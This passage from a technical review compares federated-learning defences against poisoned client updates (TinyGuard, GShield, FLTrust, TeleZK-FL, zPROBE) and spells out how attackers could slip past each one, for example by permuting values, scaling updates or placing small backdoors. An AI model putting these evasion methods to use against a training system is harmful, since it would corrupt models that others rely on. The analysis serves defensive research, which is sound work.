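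*TinyGuard* includes an adaptive attack, in which an attacker who knows the defence searches for an update that has an honest client's fingerprint but points in a harmful direction. The paper measures success by the update's cosine similarity to the harmful direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity reached 0.33 when the search put little weight on stealth and fell to about 0.07 when it put more. The paper concludes that being both stealthy and effective is "mathematically impossible", but it doesn't include results from a model trained on these updates or report how many of them the filter rejected.

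The conclusion is wrong because the fingerprint depends on which values occur in each layer, but not on which parameter each value belongs to. If an honest client's values in a layer are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, an attacker can send −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. This update has the same fingerprint but points in the opposite direction. In a real layer, the attacker can rearrange an honest update's values so that the largest ones fall where they do the most harm. The search probably missed this because it changed the values in small steps.

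### A profile learned before the attack

*GShield* keeps the form of a k-sigma rule but learns the mean and standard deviation during early rounds that it assumes are free of attackers. In each of these safe rounds, the server measures the cosine similarity between clients' gradients for the last layer, sorts the clients into two clusters and treats the larger, denser one as typical. It averages that cluster's mean similarity μ and standard deviation σ over the safe rounds. From then on, it rejects any client whose similarity s satisfies

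|s − μ|/σ > z

where z is a fixed multiplier. Attackers who join later can't alter μ or σ.

The experiments used 50 clients, 5% to 25% of them attackers, and half of the clients took part in each round. The attackers relabelled one class of examples as another, and the main measure was the percentage of the relabelled class that the model still recognised. The paper's headline gain of 43% to 65% is in percentage points and comes from a single setting, with five safe rounds and 5% attackers on CIC-Darknet2020, a set of network traffic records. In that setting, the model recognised 79.5% of the attacked class with GShield, compared with 36.2% with the best rival defence and 14.6% with the worst.

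GShield's lead over the best of its four rivals (Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and FLAME) varied widely across the tests with five safe rounds:

| Dataset | 5% attackers | 10% attackers | 25% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 43.3 points | 8.4 points | 76.6 points |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 4.8 points | 17.6 points | 23.8 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.4 points | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |
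| EMNIST digits | 2.2 points | 3.4 points | 10.7 points |

The competing defences did much worse on CIC-Darknet2020 with 5% attackers than with 10%, the reverse of what one would expect. With the trimmed mean, for example, the model recognised 14.6% of the attacked class at 5% attackers and 76.0% at 10%. The headline figure may therefore partly reflect an unusual run. GShield's advantage at 25% attackers is more convincing because it led on all four datasets.

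Because the profile is learned in the safe rounds, an attacker who takes part from the beginning can influence it. Honest behaviour can also change after the profile is fixed. Early in training, clients' gradients tend to agree because the model has obvious errors to correct. Later, the shared part shrinks and the noise remains. If the shared part is as long as the noise, two honest gradients have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. If it shrinks to a third of that length, the similarity drops to 0.1, and limits learned in the first rounds could reject nearly every client. This evidently didn't happen in GShield's experiments, which lasted 50 or 100 rounds. Updating the profile would help with longer training, but it would also let attackers move the profile gradually. The paper leaves both updating and adaptive attackers to future work.

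An attacker who stays within GShield's limits still has a lot of freedom. The score covers only the last layer, so a client can poison the other layers, as with CustodianFL's single-layer check. Cosine similarity also ignores an update's length, so multiplying an accepted update by 1,000 doesn't change its score, and GShield's algorithm doesn't limit length separately.

### Clean data on the server

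Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, limit length as well as direction. The server collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and trains on it in every round to produce a reference update. It then does the following:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between each client's update and the reference, and replaces negative values with zero. The result is the client's trust score.
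2. It rescales every client's update to the length of the reference.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score.

The cut-off is a right angle and does not depend on a standard deviation. A client gains nothing by sending very large values, because the server reduces the update's magnitude.

With a root dataset of about 100 examples, FLTrust misclassified 4% of MNIST test images when 60% of clients were attackers who knew the defence and optimised their updates against it. Plain averaging had the same error rate with no attack. Cao and colleagues also prove that the distance between the trained model and the best model stays bounded for any number of attackers, assuming that the root data and every client's data come from the same distribution. The bound grows with the number of parameters d, roughly in proportion to √(d/number of root examples). With 100 root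 examples and a million parameters, the theorem therefore guarantees little, and the experiments are better evidence for models of that size.

FLTrust has held up well in later comparisons. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. Under the eight attacks in which clients manipulate their updates directly, average accuracy was as follows:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
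|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% |

FLTrust had the best average on both datasets. The gap was widest on MNIST when clients had different data and sent a gradient after every step, with 88.3% for FLTrust and 52.3% for the median. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success partly to a server model trained on the same distribution as the clients' data, which a real server might not have.

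*Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust with ten clients fine-tuning an existing model. FLTrust kept a backdoor's success rate near zero until every client was malicious. Every client had a positive trust score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded anyone. The protection came from giving attackers less weight and limiting the length of their updates. With half of the clients malicious, the backdoor's success rate rose from 3.00% in round 40 to 4.02% in round 50.

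In principle, an attacker who knows the reference can earn more trust than honest clients. A reference based on 100 examples is noisy, so honest updates might have a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with it. Attackers who send an update at 45 degrees to the reference would have a similarity of 0.71. If they made up 20% of clients, they would hold 47% of the total trust and could move the model perpendicular to the reference by about a third of the reference's length in each round. Cao and colleagues tested optimised attacks in which the attacker knew the reference, and these didn't raise the error on MNIST, so this possibility may matter more for larger models or noisier references.

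Unrepresentative root data cause problems more reliably. In *XFED*, taking too many root examples from one class lowered FLTrust's accuracy when there was no attack and made it more vulnerable to poisoning. The success rate of backdoors against FLTrust ranged from 0.46% to 48.01% in *Buffer is All You Need* (2025), depending on how the clients' data differed. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou, 2026) addresses this by computing trust separately within groups of similar clients. This improved on FLTrust by more than 50% on CIFAR-10 under two attacks, but it requires a trusted reference for each group.

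A clean dataset far too small to train a good model can still be large enough for the server to judge the clients. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) compared central training on clean data alone with federated training under a different defence that also uses trusted data. With 100 clean images, central training reached at most 28.7% accuracy, whereas federated training reached 89.4% even though 60% of clients had flipped their labels. With 1,500 images, the figures were 60.9% and 91.3%.

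### A range enforced by proof

A server can also fix the limits in advance and require each client to prove that its update lies within them. Jayaraman and Delhibabu (2026) do this for medical devices in *TeleZK-FL*, using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The client converts its update to 8-bit integers and proves that no coordinate exceeds a bound γ in absolute value. The server discards any update without a valid proof and averages the rest. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, a client has a negligible chance of getting a larger value accepted, regardless of how many attackers there are or what they send.

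Jayaraman and Delhibabu state that the guarantee covers only poisoning that relies on large values. A backdoor made of small changes can satisfy the bound. The proof covers the model's predictions on the training data but not the full gradient calculation, so a client could pass the checks with a subtly corrupted training routine. They ran no attacks and measured only overhead and accuracy. With five clients, the area under the ROC curve, a measure of diagnostic accuracy where 1 is perfect, was 0.877 for chest X-rays and 0.891 for heart recordings, compared with 0.878 and 0.894 for ordinary federated learning.

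If one of five clients is an attacker and sends γ in every coordinate, it stays inside the range and moves the average by γ/5 in each. A fixed bound also becomes looser as honest updates vary less over training. If γ equals 3σ at the start and the standard deviation of honest updates later falls to a tenth of σ, the bound is 30 times the new standard deviation, and one attacker in five can shift the average by six new standard deviations. Lowering γ on a schedule would help, but the server would have to predict how quickly honest updates shrink.

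TeleZK-FL doesn't need a proof for the range check, because the server receives the 8-bit updates and could check them directly. A range proof is essential only when the updates are hidden from the server.

### What each threshold costs

| Threshold | Honest clients most at risk | Trusted input | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median and MAD | Those who differ from a closely agreeing majority | None | Sorting the values of every coordinate, or one score per client |
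| GShield | Late joiners, or everyone if gradients drift | 5 to 15 rounds without attackers | 0.36 seconds on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.02 for the median |
| FLTrust | Those whose data differ from the root dataset | About 100 clean examples | Training on the root dataset in every round |
| TeleZK-FL | Those with unusually large updates | A suitable value of γ | 84 milliseconds per client for the proof, and 1.2 seconds to verify 100 proofs |

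The timings come from different hardware and measure different tasks, so they show only the order of magnitude. TeleZK-FL's 84 milliseconds, measured on a Raspberry Pi, is hard to reconcile with its test of single layers, in which one layer with about 262,000 weights took 105 milliseconds. The full model has about 2.2 million parameters.

When clients encrypt their updates, a threshold based on the mean is easier to compute than the alternatives. In secure aggregation, a common scheme, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The random numbers cancel when the server adds up all the updates, so the server obtains the total but no individual value. The mean requires one such total, and the standard deviation also requires the total of the squared values. A median requires computationally heavy comparisons between hidden values. GShield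 and FLTrust both require each client's individual update to measure its direction. This helps explain why designers of private systems keep using three-sigma rules despite their low breakdown point.

*zPROBE* (Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2022) combines a median with secure aggregation. The server randomly divides 50 clients into seven groups and learns only the average of each group. It takes the median of the seven averages as the centre and a multiple of their standard deviation as the cut-off. Each client then proves in zero knowledge that its hidden update lies within the limits. With 25% attackers, accuracy on MNIST stayed within 0.6 percentage points of its level without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, each client's work took 453 milliseconds per round, compared with 214 for secure aggregation alone. Using the median of the group averages directly as the update lowered accuracy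 by 28.6%, because it ignored most of what the honest clients had learned.

The grouping weakens the median's protection. If 12 of the 50 clients are attackers, on average fewer than one of the seven groups is free of them. The scale is still a standard deviation that attackers can inflate, so Ghodsi and colleagues lower the multiplier until no more clients pass than the server expects to be honest. The server therefore needs an upper limit on the share of attackers.

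To save time, zPROBE also checks only a random sample of coordinates. In a model with 60,000 parameters, checking 15 of them gives a 99.5% chance of catching a client that pushes 30% of its coordinates outside the limits. A client that changes a single coordinate has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of being caught, however large the change.
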